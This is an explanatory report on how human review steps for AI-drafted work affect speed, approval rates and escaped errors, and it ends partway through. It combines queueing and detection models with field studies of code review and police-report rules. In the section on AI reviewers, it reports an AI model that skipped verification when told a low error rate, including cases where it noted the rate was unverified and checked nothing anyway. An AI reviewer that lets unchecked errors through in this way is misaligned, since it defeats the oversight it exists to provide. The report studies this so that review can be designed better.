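# How the number of human review steps affects the speed, approval and accuracy of AI-assisted work

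## What counts as a review step, and how are its effects measured?

Organisations now use artificial intelligence to write program code, replies to patients, police reports, and recommendations on whom to hire. Usually a person checks the result before anyone relies on it, and sometimes several people check it in turn. Each check takes time and should catch mistakes, but how much time and how many mistakes depend on what the checker does. Researchers have not always measured these things in the same way. Few studies have directly varied the number of human checks on AI output, so much of the evidence comes from work without AI, such as breast screening, or from records at software companies whose review practices changed.

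### From draft to release

When an officer's body camera records a traffic stop, an AI program can turn the audio into a written narrative. That narrative is a *draft*, which here means any AI-produced text, code, reading or proposed decision that no person has yet accepted. California's SB 524, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, requires the officer to sign the report, verifying that they reviewed its contents and that the facts are true. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 524*, the police agency must also keep the AI's first draft for as long as it keeps the official report, plus an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which footage went into the report.

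The officer's signature is a *review step*, a point at which a person must look at a draft and approve, change or reject it before it moves on. The law requires one review step, and a department that also makes a sergeant approve every report has two. If the department then buys software that compares the narrative with the recording and flags mismatches, it has added an *AI check* but still has two human review steps.

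That definition depends on what "must look" means. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, draft guidance from Britain's data protection regulator on automated decision-making, sets conditions for human involvement to count as meaningful. The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision and enough training to understand the system's limits, and must step in before the decision takes effect. Occasional spot checks don't count, because no human reviews the decisions between them. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives a recruitment example in which a manager reads the applications that a scoring tool marks green but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The regulator treats those rejections as solely automated, even though a human clicks the button.

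A review step becomes a *rubber stamp* when approval no longer depends on whether the draft is sound. This can happen because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself, or because reviewers have too much work.

### Pull requests, and who sees what

Much of the field data concerns software, because programmers' reviews leave dated records. A *pull request* is a proposed change to a software project, which other people review and then merge (accept) or close. On the code-hosting site GitHub, a reviewer files one of three verdicts, which GitHub's *Pull request reviews* lists as comment, approve and request changes. A project can require a set number of approvals before a change is merged, according to GitHub's *Reviewing changes in pull requests*. Authors cannot approve their own pull requests. Under the rules in GitHub's *Approving a pull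 request with required reviews*, a person who assigns a task to Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, also cannot approve the resulting pull request, whereas California's officer may both commission a draft and sign it off.

The required number of approvals is no longer a fair guide to the number of human review steps. GitHub announced in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) that administrators can let Copilot's approval count toward the required total. The option is off by default, but with it on, a project that requires two approvals may have only one human review step.

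Two human approvals can also happen in sequence or in parallel. A sergeant sees a police report only after the officer has signed it, so the waits add up, but the sergeant gets a corrected text. If two reviewers open a pull request at the same time, the wait is only as long as the slower review, though both read the same uncorrected draft and may well encounter the same mistake.

It also matters whether a reviewer knows the earlier verdict. English breast screening uses *double reading*, in which two readers each interpret the same medical image. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, analysed 1.1 million such screenings, none involving AI. When the first reader had recalled a woman for further tests after her first screening, the probability that the second reader also recalled her was 74.7% if the second reader could see that decision and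 69.8% if not. Hospital nurses rarely double-check medicines independently. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a research review, cites observations in which nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double checks but only about 1% of checks were fully independent. Independence matters when counting review steps because the simplest arithmetic for combining checks assumes it.

### Turnaround

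The three outcomes to measure are speed, approval and accuracy. The measure of speed is *turnaround*, the time from the start of a piece of work to its release, including waiting and rework. Suppose the program drafts the police report at 15:00 on Monday, and the officer spends 20 minutes checking and signing it. The sergeant opens it at 9:00 on Tuesday, reads for 10 minutes and sends it back because a street name is wrong. The officer returns the corrected version at 11:15. The sergeant opens it again at 14:00, reads for five minutes and approves it.

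Turnaround is 23 hours and 5 minutes. *Active review time*, when a reviewer is examining the draft, is 35 minutes. Training the sergeant to read twice as fast would cut this by seven and a half minutes. *Queue time*, when the draft is waiting for a reviewer, is 20 hours and 25 minutes. The remaining 2 hours and 5 minutes are rework, including the time the report sat on the officer's desk.

Companies define these measures differently. Meta (2022) tracks "Time In Review", the hours a code change spends waiting for reviewers to act, and "Eyeball Time", its term for active review time, the total time reviewers spend looking at the change. Meta monitors Eyeball Time as a safeguard because it should fall if a push for speed leads reviewers to approve changes without checking them properly. Averages can hide slow reviews. In early 2021, the median change at Meta spent only a few hours in review,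 but for the slowest quarter the time rose by as much as a day.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) splits the turnaround time of 196,212 pull requests at one software company into coding, pickup and review lead. Pickup is the queue time between the opening of the pull request and the first human review. Review lead runs from that first review to the merge or closure, and includes further queueing, active review and rework. By these definitions, the police report has a review lead of 5 hours and 5 minutes, of which the sergeant spent 15 minutes reading. The researchers ignored bot reviews when marking the end of pickup. Otherwise, a bot that replied within seconds would have cut the measured pickup to seconds, and the wait for a human would have counted as review lead.

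### Why an approval rate says little by itself

The *approval rate* is the share of reviewed drafts that reviewers accept, and anyone reporting it needs to state whether they are counting reviews or finished drafts. The sergeant reviewed the police report twice and approved it once, so the approval rate is 50% if we count reviews and 100% if we count finished drafts.

Even when it is clear what is being counted, an approval rate is hard to interpret because it doesn't measure how accurately reviewers judge the work. Two teams could each approve 90 of 100 drafts even if Team A's reviewer rejected every defective draft and no others, while Team B's reviewer rejected ten at random.

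| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Defective drafts among the 100 | 10 | 30 |
| Drafts rejected | 10, all defective | 10, of which about 3 defective |
| Drafts approved | 90 | 90 |
| Defective drafts among those approved | 0 | about 27 (30%) |

The algebra shows why. Let *p* be the share of drafts that are defective, *d* the share of defective drafts that the reviewer rejects, and *f* the share of sound drafts that the reviewer rejects. Then

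approval rate = *p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*).

Team A has *p* = 0.1, *d* = 1 and *f* = 0. Team B has *p* = 0.3 and *d* = *f* = 0.1. Both teams have an approval rate of 90%. A manager who sees only that rate cannot tell them apart, because one observed number cannot determine three unknowns. Team B's reviewer rejects one draft in ten and presumably looks diligent, but is a rubber stamp in the strict sense because *d* equals *f*.

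*Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) treats the higher merge rate of human-written pull requests, compared with bot-written ones, as a proxy for better quality. That may be correct, but the merge rate alone cannot establish it, because pull requests are rejected for many reasons. *Pomona* (2026) describes a code-improvement tool at Bloomberg. One team accepted 32 of the tool's 39 pull requests, and four of the seven rejections were duplicates, created because the tool had run twice before anyone reviewed its first attempt.

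Reviewers also disagree about the same work, which makes their verdicts a noisy measure. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the AI evaluation group METR showed maintainers of three open-source projects 47 human-written changes that those projects had already merged, without telling them the source. The maintainers accepted 68%, so about one verdict in three went against the original decision. They lacked their usual automated tests, which may explain part of the disagreement.

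### Errors caught and errors that escape

Three terms describe accuracy. The *detection rate* is the share of a draft's errors that a reviewer finds. If every defective draft contains exactly one error, it equals *d* above. A *false alarm* is a sound draft that a reviewer rejects or sends back. An *escaped error* is one that remains after the last review step.

Studies have to report detection and false alarms together, because a reviewer can raise detection simply by objecting more often. Screening without AI shows a clear trade-off between detecting more and raising fewer false alarms.

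In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, a study of 99,013 mammograms, a second reader who could not see the first reader's decision recalled another 612 women. Of those, 82 had cancer, and the other 530 recalls were false alarms.

Escaped errors are the hardest quantity to count because people can only report the ones they notice. If readers eventually noticed one in five of Team B's 27 defective approvals, the team would log five or six complaints and estimate its error rate at about 6%, when the true rate is 30%.

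Most field studies measure errors only partially. A study by He and colleagues counted reverts (pull requests that undo earlier ones) and bug fixes that came soon after a merge. Neither rose with AI use, but the researchers caution that both measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. Cooper and colleagues counted cancers diagnosed within three years of a screening that had not led to a recall. They had to class women without follow-up data as correctly cleared, so the count may leave out some missed cancers.

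The alternative is an audit, in which someone re-examines a sample of approved work. When errors are rare, the sample must be large. Even if 100 approved drafts contain no errors, a true error rate of up to about 3% remains plausible. Auditors also miss errors. California's record-keeping rule helps them by requiring the first draft to be kept. The digital rights group EFF notes that judges, defence lawyers and auditors can use that draft to tell the officer's words from the program's. To find errors that the officer left in place, an auditor needs the footage, which the audit trail identifies.

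### Kinds of evidence

An experimenter who plants errors in drafts knows how many there are, and can calculate detection and false-alarm rates directly. These experiments are less realistic, though, because participants know they are being studied and errors are often far more common than in real work.

The best way to isolate the effect of a second check is a randomised trial that assigns some drafts to one check and others to two. Most existing trials of review processes vary something else. In *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023), researchers at Meta tested the effect of naming an individual reviewer when a whole team might otherwise wait for someone to volunteer. Time in review fell by 11.6%, and the safeguard measures did not worsen. In a trial of extra steps, if the same people handle both groups of drafts, the extra checks lengthen everyone's queue and the comparison understates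 the delay. Randomising whole groups of colleagues instead of individual drafts reduces that problem, and Meta built its testing system to allow it.

Before-and-after field data cover real work at a scale no experiment matches, but several things usually change at once. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68% as AI use spread. Over the same period, the AI models improved, management set a public productivity target and the volume of work tripled. The researchers describe the company-wide review trends without claiming to have isolated a cause. Comparisons between groups have a similar weakness, as the screening data of Cooper and colleagues show. First readers recalled 5.09% of women in the group where the second reader was blinded and 5.35% in the other group. Blinding the second reader could not have affected the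 first readers, so the groups evidently differed in other ways.

Field data also include only what reviewers leave on record. He and colleagues distinguish a *substantive review*, with at least one comment written by a person, from a *silent approval*, with none, but count both as human review. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, class pull requests without comments as unreviewed, so a silently approved change can count as reviewed in one study and unreviewed in the other. Of the 33,596 AI-written pull requests in their main sample, 61% had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only from AI and 16% had some human participation. The 16% overstates how much people checked the work, because 28% of the human comments were instructions to an AI agent.

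Results can also depend on how the data are averaged. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that AI-written pull requests typically had a review rate 8.1 percentage points below that of other pull requests, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the data by contributor. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) averages within each project first so that the largest projects do not dominate the result.

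Simulations and formulas show what follows from a set of assumptions. The two-team table, a very small example, shows that a 90% approval rate does not imply sound work, but not how many real reviewers behave like Team B's. A single case, such as a documented failure or one Bloomberg team's 39 pull requests, can establish that something happens, and often how, but not how common it is. The cases that become public are also seldom ones in which a reviewer caught the mistake.

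## How many more errors should each extra check catch?

Suppose each reviewer finds a share *s* of the errors in a batch of drafts, and that a miss by one reviewer makes a miss by the next neither more nor less likely. The first reviewer misses 1 − *s* of the errors, the second misses the same share of what is left, and so on. After *n* reviewers, the share of errors that escape is

(1 − *s*)ⁿ.

If 100 of 1,000 drafts contain one error each, and each reviewer finds 60% of the remaining errors, then on average 40 errors remain after one review, 16 after two and 6.4 after three. The third reviewer is as good as the first but catches about 10 errors instead of 60, because the first two have already caught 84.

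If a review takes ten minutes, every draft goes through every check, and authors fix errors as reviewers find them, each check takes 10,000 minutes in total. The first check takes 167 minutes per error caught, the second 417 and the third 1,042.

### Easy errors and hard ones

These figures are too optimistic, because some errors are harder to find than others. Tierney (1983), in *The Hazards of Optimal Proofreading*, notes that most readers will spot "adn" more easily than a misspelling in the title of a German mathematics journal. In an AI-drafted police report, a sergeant can easily see a garbled sentence, but would need the footage to notice that the program had attributed one person's words to another.

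Suppose half of the 100 errors are easy, so that each reviewer finds 90% of them, and half are hard, so that each reviewer finds 30%. The first reviewer still catches 60 errors, 45 easy and 15 hard. But 35 of the 40 that remain are hard, so the second reviewer catches only 15 more.

| Check | Errors left if all are equally hard | Minutes per error caught | Errors left if half are easy, half hard | Minutes per error caught |
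|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 167 | 40 | 167 |
| Second | 16 | 417 | 25 | 667 |
| Third | 6.4 | 1,042 | 17.2 | 1,282 |
| Fourth | 2.6 | 2,604 | 12.0 | 1,927 |

A manager who measured only the first check could not tell the two cases apart, and would expect the second check to catch many more errors than it does. The fourth check catches more errors in the case where half of them are hard, because more are left by then, even though a reviewer finds only 30% of the remaining hard ones.

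Nobody in this example copies a colleague or trusts one too much. Each reviewer makes a fresh attempt at each error, and the overlap arises only because they all struggle with the same ones. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, proved that this happens whenever errors differ in difficulty. If *m* is the chance that a reviewer misses a particular error, the chance that two reviewers both miss an error picked at random is

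(average of *m*)² + variance of *m*.

Here *m* is 0.1 for easy errors and 0.7 for hard ones. The average is 0.4 and the variance is 0.09, so the squared average plus the variance is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25, or 25 errors in 100. The independence formula omits the variance. Because a variance cannot be negative, the formula never overstates how many errors escape, and it is exact only if all errors are equally hard. The idea came from research on running several separately written versions of a program as a safeguard. As *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* recounts, Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985 that such versions fail together more often than independence would imply.

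Littlewood and colleagues applied their result to an experiment, with no AI involved, in which computer science students looked for eight planted faults in each of two simulated railway signalling programs. Some students read the code and others tested the running program. On the second program, the average code reader missed 44% of the faults. If two readers' misses were independent, together they would miss 19.4%. Using the miss rate for each fault, the researchers calculated that a pair would miss 25.3%. The students worked alone, so this figure doesn't account for how people might check differently when they know a colleague is also checking. Later experiments address this.

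Pairing a code reader with a tester would catch more faults than pairing two readers. Testers working alone missed 49% of the faults, slightly more than readers did, but they missed different ones. One fault was missed by 94% of testers but only 15% of readers, and another by 81% of readers but only 28% of testers. One reader plus one tester would miss 17.9% of faults, less than two readers would and less than the 21.7% expected if the reader's and tester's misses were independent. On the first program, the faults that the two groups tended to miss overlapped slightly, so the mixed pair would miss 19.9%, a little more than expected under independence but still less than the 23.5% for two readers.

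The same thing can happen in the example of 100 errors. If the second reviewer catches 30% of the errors that are easy for the first reviewer and 90% of those that are hard for the first, the second still catches 60% overall, but only 7 errors get past both reviewers instead of 25.

Organisations cannot see which errors are hard to find, so they can be misled by a well-known formula for estimating how many errors two reviewers both missed. If one reviewer finds *a* errors, the other finds *b*, and *c* of them are the same, then both missed roughly (*a* − *c*)(*b* − *c*)/*c*. Weisstein's *Proofreading Mistakes* gives this formula and cites a 1976 article by George Pólya. If there are 100 equally hard errors and the reviewers find 60 each, with 36 in common, the formula correctly gives 16. If half the errors are easy and half are hard, the reviewers might still find 60 each but have 45 in common,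 and the formula gives 5 when 25 remain. Greater overlap makes the reviewers appear more thorough, even if they overlap because both found the easy errors.

### False alarms add up too

Extra reviewers also have more chances to object to sound work. If each wrongly rejects 5% of sound drafts and all of them must approve, one reviewer turns away 45 of the 900 sound drafts, two turn away 88 and three turn away 128. First-pass approval, the share of drafts that every reviewer accepts the first time, falls from 89.5% with one reviewer to about 83% with two and 78% with three. (These figures assume that errors are equally hard. With the mix of easy and hard errors they are about a point higher, because more defective drafts get through.)

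The third reviewer adds about 10 caught errors and about 41 rejected sound drafts. By then most rejected drafts are sound, and authors who notice this may start to argue with rejections instead of looking for errors. The calculation assumes that reviewers' false alarms are independent, which is probably too pessimistic. If some sound drafts look suspicious to every reviewer, false alarms overlap as misses do, and the number of rejected sound drafts grows more slowly.

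### Blocking, voting and arbitration

So far, any reviewer could block a draft. An organisation could instead let the majority decide, or use arbitration, in which two people review each draft and a third decides only when they disagree. The table shows the results of each rule for the same 1,000 drafts, assuming that the arbitrator is no better than the other reviewers.

| Rule | Errors that escape, all equally hard | Errors that escape, half easy and half hard | Sound drafts rejected | Reviews |
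|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 40 | 40 | 45 | 1,000 |
| Two, either may block | 16 | 25 | 88 | 2,000 |
| Three, any may block | 6.4 | 17.2 | 128 | 3,000 |
| Three, majority decides | 35.2 | 40.6 | 6.5 | 3,000 |
| Two, with a third to arbitrate | 35.2 | 40.6 | 6.5 | about 2,100 |
| Up to three in turn, one approval is enough | 78.4 | 62.2 | 0.1 | about 1,150 |

Majority voting nearly eliminates false alarms, but three voting reviewers catch hardly more errors than one reviewer. With the mix of easy and hard errors, they catch slightly fewer. Each reviewer has only a 30% chance of noticing a hard error, so the one who notices it usually loses the vote.

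Arbitration by an ordinary reviewer gives the same results as a majority vote but needs about 900 fewer reviews. It could also be more accurate than voting, because the arbitrator knows there is a dispute and can hear the reason for it. An arbitrator who always decided correctly would let through only the 16 or 25 errors that both reviewers had missed, and about two sound drafts would still fail because both reviewers had rejected them.

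If the author of a rejected draft can keep asking other people until someone approves it, the organisation is using the last rule in the table, which few would choose on purpose.

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, compare such rules for organisations that accept or reject projects. They prove that a majority is the best threshold when reviewers are as likely to reject a good project as to approve a bad one and when a project picked at random would break even. If the set of projects is worse, more reviewers should have to agree before one is approved. In the example, reviewers approve 40% of defective drafts but reject only 5% of sound ones. By Sah and Stiglitz's condition, letting any of the three reviewers block a draft is better than a majority vote if an escaped error does more than about 4.2 times as much harm as a false alarm. With the easy and hard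 errors, the ratio is about 5.2. A wrong drug dose in a message to a patient would easily exceed either ratio, but a clumsy sentence in an internal memo might not.

Sah and Stiglitz also find that when work passes up a chain of approvers, the best number of levels falls if the work improves or each evaluation becomes more expensive. So an organisation that switches to a more accurate AI drafter should need fewer review steps, other things being equal. In their model a rejected project is lost permanently, whereas an AI draft is usually corrected and resubmitted. Wrongly rejecting a draft therefore does less harm, which makes strict rules more attractive than they are for investment projects.

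### When to stop

The stopping rule is to add a check only while the expected time needed to fix the errors it would catch is greater than the time the check takes. With the mix of easy and hard errors, a second check is worthwhile if an escaped error takes more than 667 minutes to fix, and a third if it takes more than 1,282 minutes. At 500 minutes, the organisation should stop after one check, but if it used the independence formula it would add a second.

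Tierney writes the same rule for proofreading. Let λ be the expected number of errors at the start. The best number of readings is the smallest *k* for which

λ × average of *s*(1 − *s*)ᵏ ≤ cost of a reading ÷ cost of an undetected error,

where the average runs over errors of different difficulty. The left side is the number of errors that the next reading should catch. It shrinks with every reading, so once a check fails to pay for itself, no later check of the same kind will pay either. A different kind of check might, because it has different hard errors.

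An organisation should also count the work that a check creates. If each of the second reviewer's roughly 45 false alarms takes 20 minutes to resolve, the second check takes about 730 minutes per error caught instead of 667. Repairing an error also takes time, so the benefit of catching it is the cost of letting it through minus the cost of the repair. Any loss from waiting for the check should be counted too.

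The rule seems to require knowing the number of errors, which nobody knows. *Stopping rules for proofreading* (1989) treats the number of misprints as unknown and random. If it follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare and unrelated events, the best plan is to fix the number of readings in advance, because the number of misprints found so far doesn't help predict how many are left. If it follows a binomial distribution, the best plan in many important cases is to decide after each reading whether one more would be worthwhile.

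### How long a check should last

A reviewer can also change how long each check takes. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models this choice for someone checking an AI draft. If the draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is

1 − e^(−*V*/κ),

where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there.

The formula comes from the hunt for submarines. *Search Games* (Hohzaki, 2016) traces the academic study of search to Bernard Koopman's 1946 account of the US Navy's wartime operations against German U-boats. *The Theory of Search. II. Target Detection* (Koopman, 1956) treats a lookout's successive glimpses as essentially independent trials. If each glimpse has a small chance *g* of success, the chance of missing the target in all *n* glimpses is (1 − *g*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*gn*). This is the independence formula again, with glimpses in place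 of reviewers. Under this law, two people who each check for ten minutes catch exactly as much as one person who checks for twenty. A second person therefore helps only because of something the law leaves out, such as a tendency to miss different errors from the first.

Lijo's reviewer wants to minimise total minutes, including those that other people later spend on escaped errors. Let *p* be the share of drafts with an error, *R* the minutes needed to repair an error that the reviewer finds, and *c* the minutes that an escaped error costs. The first minute of checking finds an error with a probability of about *p*/κ and saves *c* − *R* minutes when it does. It is worth spending only if *p* is above

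*p*₀ = κ/(*c* − *R*).

Above that threshold, the reviewer should check for κ ln(*p*/*p*₀) minutes, after which another minute of checking would save less than a minute. Lijo notes that this is the simplest case of a result in Koopman's *The Theory of Search* (1957) on how to divide limited search effort among many places.

In Lijo's example, an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair and 600 minutes to deal with if it escapes, which puts the threshold at 0.85%. If the AI makes an error in 10% of drafts, the reviewer should check each one for about 12 minutes. If a better AI errs in only 1%, less than a minute is enough. In both cases 0.85% of drafts go out with an error, because the reviewer stops when the remaining risk falls to the threshold. A better AI therefore saves time but does not reduce escaped errors until its own error rate drops below 0.85%, at which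 point checking should stop. Lijo calculates that a team would need to audit 352 drafts and find no errors to be 95% confident that the rate is below that level.

Suppose the AI makes an error in 10% of drafts but the reviewer believes the figure is 1%. The reviewer checks for under a minute, and 8.5% of drafts go out with an error instead of 0.85%. Shorter checks and fewer repairs save about 12 minutes per draft, but the additional errors that get through waste about 46. The organisation therefore loses 33.5 minutes per draft while its timesheets record a saving. A reviewer who instead overestimates the error rate tenfold wastes only about seven minutes per draft.

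### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo tested parts of the model on an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, so the results are not evidence about people. The drafts were short briefs with nine financial figures from company filings, and some contained one planted wrong figure. The reviewer could look up one line of a filing at a time, so checking a whole brief took nine lookups. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so looking up all nine lines was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error.

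When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, it checked more on average as the rate rose, which matches the model's prediction. But in 96% of 120 reviews it looked up either nothing or all nine lines, rather than adjusting its effort gradually. At an error rate of 2% it usually checked nothing, at 5% it checked everything about half the time, and from 10% upwards it always checked everything.

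Lijo also gave the AI reviewer 40 drafts from a batch in which 30% had an error, once with the true rate and once with a stated rate of 3%. With the false rate, it made about seven fewer lookups per draft, and wrong figures got through in 22.5% of the briefs. With the true rate, none got through. By the time values in the instructions, the false rate saved the reviewer 21 minutes of checking per draft but let through errors counted as 135 minutes. The reviewer corrected the wrong figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed it, so the harm came entirely from making fewer lookups. A warning to treat the stated rate as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the AI noted that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing.

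This is good evidence that one AI model, with explicit prices in its instructions, checks less when someone overstates the drafter's reliability. The study was small (540 sessions), and the errors were artificial because the AI that wrote the drafts made no mistakes of its own in 140 briefs. A human reviewer seldom knows the error rate or the price of a mistake, and gets tired or bored in ways the experiment could not capture.

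### What survives if the assumptions change

The model's most robust finding is that over-trust makes work faster and worse. Lijo proves that, for any relationship between checking time and detection, a reviewer who believes the error rate is lower never checks for longer or lets fewer errors through. The proof assumes that the reviewer weighs the trade-offs sensibly and that each draft contains at most one error that matters. Including false alarms, which the model leaves out, would change the number of minutes spent checking but not the direction of the effect.

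The simple formulas depend more on their assumptions. With other detection curves, checking time no longer rises in step with the logarithm of the error rate, and the share of errors that escape changes as the AI improves. If the reviewer stops at the first error found instead of reading the whole draft, the share of drafts that go out with an error rises slightly as the AI improves, from 0.60% when it errs in 30% of drafts to 0.84% when it errs in 2%. The constant escape rate also depends on the search never covering everything. In the experiment, nine lookups covered the whole brief, and no errors escaped when the reviewer used all nine.

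The assumption that reviewers count other people's losses as their own may be the least realistic. In Lijo's example, an escaped error loses 600 minutes, but much of that time may belong to a customer or another department. If the reviewer counts the loss as only 60 minutes, the threshold rises from 0.85% to 10%, and a reviewer whose AI makes errors in 9% of drafts would rationally approve every draft without looking.

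## How much time does each review step add?

Reading can be a small part of the time a review takes. The police report in the earlier example took 23 hours, largely because the sergeant did not open it until the next morning. Only 35 minutes were spent on review. Drafts also wait behind other drafts, and this wait grows much faster than the workload.

### A queue with one reviewer

If a reviewer can finish *μ* drafts a day and *λ* arrive, the simplest model in queueing theory says that a draft spends an average of

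1/(*μ* − *λ*) days

in the review step, counting both the wait and the reading. The table shows the result for a reviewer who can finish ten drafts a day.

| Drafts arriving per day | Average days in the step | Days waiting | Days in review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 9.5 | 2 | 1.9 | 0.1 |

Increasing the load from 8 drafts a day to 9.5 adds 19% more work but quadruples the delay, and all of the added delay is waiting time. The cause is uneven timing. When no drafts are waiting, the reviewer can't use the idle time to get ahead. When several arrive together, the reviewer can clear the backlog only with spare capacity, which is just half a draft a day when 9.5 drafts arrive daily.

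The formula assumes that drafts arrive at random moments, that most reviews are short but a few are very long (an exponential distribution), and that one person reviews the drafts in order and does nothing else. If every review took the same time, the wait before review would halve, and the total at nine drafts a day would be 0.55 days instead of one. Drafts that arrive in bursts wait longer, which matters when an AI agent can open 20 pull requests at once. The formula also leaves out nights, meetings and the reviewer's other work, so in practice drafts often wait even when the reviewer has plenty of spare capacity. It doesn't account for reviewers hurrying when drafts pile up, which may shorten the wait but probably lets more errors through.

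These are long-run averages, and a heavily loaded queue takes months to reach them. *Queue & AI* (2026) describes a hypothetical software team whose first quarterly report after adopting an AI assistant looks encouraging. Six months later, review queues are longer and senior engineers spend more time correcting code that had looked fine. The problems in this example come partly from defects that surface late, but a queue running close to capacity could by itself cause a similar lag before problems appear.

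### When reviewers send drafts back

A rejected draft usually returns for another review. If the reviewer sends back a share *r* of drafts each time, the average total time that a draft spends in the step becomes

1/(*μ*(1 − *r*) − *λ*) days.

With 8 new drafts a day, that is half a day if the reviewer never sends anything back, one day if *r* is 10% and two days if it is 15%. At 20%, the 8 new drafts lead to 10 reviews a day, which is the most the reviewer can do, and the queue never reaches a steady length. The author's time for making corrections is extra. The formula slightly overestimates the time because it counts the second review as being as long as the first.

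Rejecting a sound draft takes up as much of the review queue as rejecting a flawed one, so a reviewer who does this delays everyone's drafts.

### Adding a second step

If a second reviewer with the same capacity checks everything the first one approves, the delay doubles. At 8 drafts a day with no rejections, it rises from half a day to one day. If both reviewers receive each draft at the same time, the delay averages 0.7 days.

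Doubling the review time is a favourable case because it assumes the organisation has a second reviewer with time to spare. In many software teams, colleagues review one another's work, so requiring a second approval doubles each person's reviews. Suppose each person can finish 10 reviews a day and currently gets 4, and a draft takes a sixth of a day, including waiting time. With two approvals in sequence, each person gets 8 reviews a day and each step takes half a day, so the draft takes a full day, six times as long as before. If each person had started with 5 or more reviews a day, the second approval would have made the queue keep growing.

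Review time also depends on where a rejected draft goes. If each of two reviewers sends back 10% of drafts, and the author returns the corrected version to whoever objected, the two steps take two days in total. Some organisations cancel earlier approvals whenever a draft changes. Under that rule, the first reviewer does 9.9 reviews a day, and the two steps take 11 days, 10 of them at the first step.

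These are calculations. The large field studies of AI-written code compare firms or developers before and after they adopted AI tools, so they show what happens when more drafts reach the existing review steps, not how much time a second required approval adds.

### What happened at 655 software firms

The most informative of these studies, *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026) by the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton, uses records from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks engineering teams' activity. The records combine code activity on GitHub with data from calendars and Jira, a program in which teams list tasks, or "issues", and mark them resolved.

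Firms adopted AI coding agents at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare changes at firms that had adopted them with changes over the same period at firms that hadn't yet. This comparison isolates the effect of the agents only if both groups would otherwise have changed in similar ways. Chen and Stratton think this is plausible because legal approval, security checks and pilot projects delay adoption much longer at some firms than at others, for reasons that may have little to do with a firm's growth.

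The November 2026 version of the paper covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms from January 2021 to August 2026. Its main estimates, according to Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, are these:

| Measure | Change after a firm adopted AI coding agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Wait for a reviewer | +59.9% |
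| Active review | +58.5% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Labour spent on coding | −22.7% |
| Labour spent on review | +43.4% |
| Resolved issues | +13.7% (borderline significance) |
| Bug reports per developer | no significant change |

The wait for a reviewer grew by a larger percentage than the number of pull requests, as expected from the queueing formula. In the example above, a reviewer who gets 8 drafts a day and can finish 10 would get almost 11 after a 35.7% increase, so the queue would keep growing. The firms prevented this by moving people from coding to reviewing.

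Much of the 58.5% increase in "active review" time per pull request is probably elapsed time, such as the gap between a reviewer's comment and the author's reply, rather than reading time. If reviewers had read 35.7% more pull requests and spent 58.5% longer on each, total reading time would have risen by about 115%, but review labour rose by only 43.4%. The combined time for waiting and active review also rose by less than either part, which is impossible if all three figures describe the same pull requests and the parts add up to the total. The samples or definitions presumably differ, so the split between waiting and reviewing is only approximate.

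Firms cannot always shorten the wait by letting any free colleague take the next draft. In theory, two reviewers who each get 9 drafts a day and can each finish 10 would hold a draft for a day with separate queues, but for about half a day with a shared one. But in Chen and Stratton's data, someone who already knew the code did 82.8% of reviews. If only one or two people understand a part of the system, every change to it has to wait for them. One engineer they interviewed described a company that had outages from AI-written code and then required senior approval for all of it. Such a rule concentrates reviews on a few people, and the formula predicts the longest waits in that case.

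The increase in finished work is less certain. The August version of the paper found no significant change in resolved issues and ruled out an increase of more than 12%, but the November version estimated an increase of 13.7%. The additional months of data and the different set of firms may explain the difference. The number of bug reports stayed steady, which is consistent with Woodruff's interpretation that reviewers caught the additional errors. But Woodruff also points out that bug report counts are very different from outage counts, on which the paper has no data, and that companies paying for this kind of analytics are probably more disciplined than most.

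Chen and Stratton also simulated the next five years. If review continues at its present pace, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as quickly as coding does, output rises by 341.4%. The exact numbers deserve little trust because the technology is changing so fast, but the gap between them gives managers a strong reason to speed up review. Woodruff notes that a team can do that with smaller changes and better tests, or by approving work that nobody has understood, and that a dashboard doesn't show which of these happened.

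Many press reports give older figures for the same study. Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software* (2026) reports that pull requests rose by 23% and the average time from submission to merge by 49%. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* gives the increase in time as 7.03 to 10.48 days, though one of its bullet points wrongly gives the 49% as the increase in comments. Infobae also reports that the share of pull requests sent back for corrections almost doubled. That may explain much of the delay, because going from sending back 10% of drafts to 20% can turn a team's one-day queue into one that keeps growing.

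### Other data on waiting

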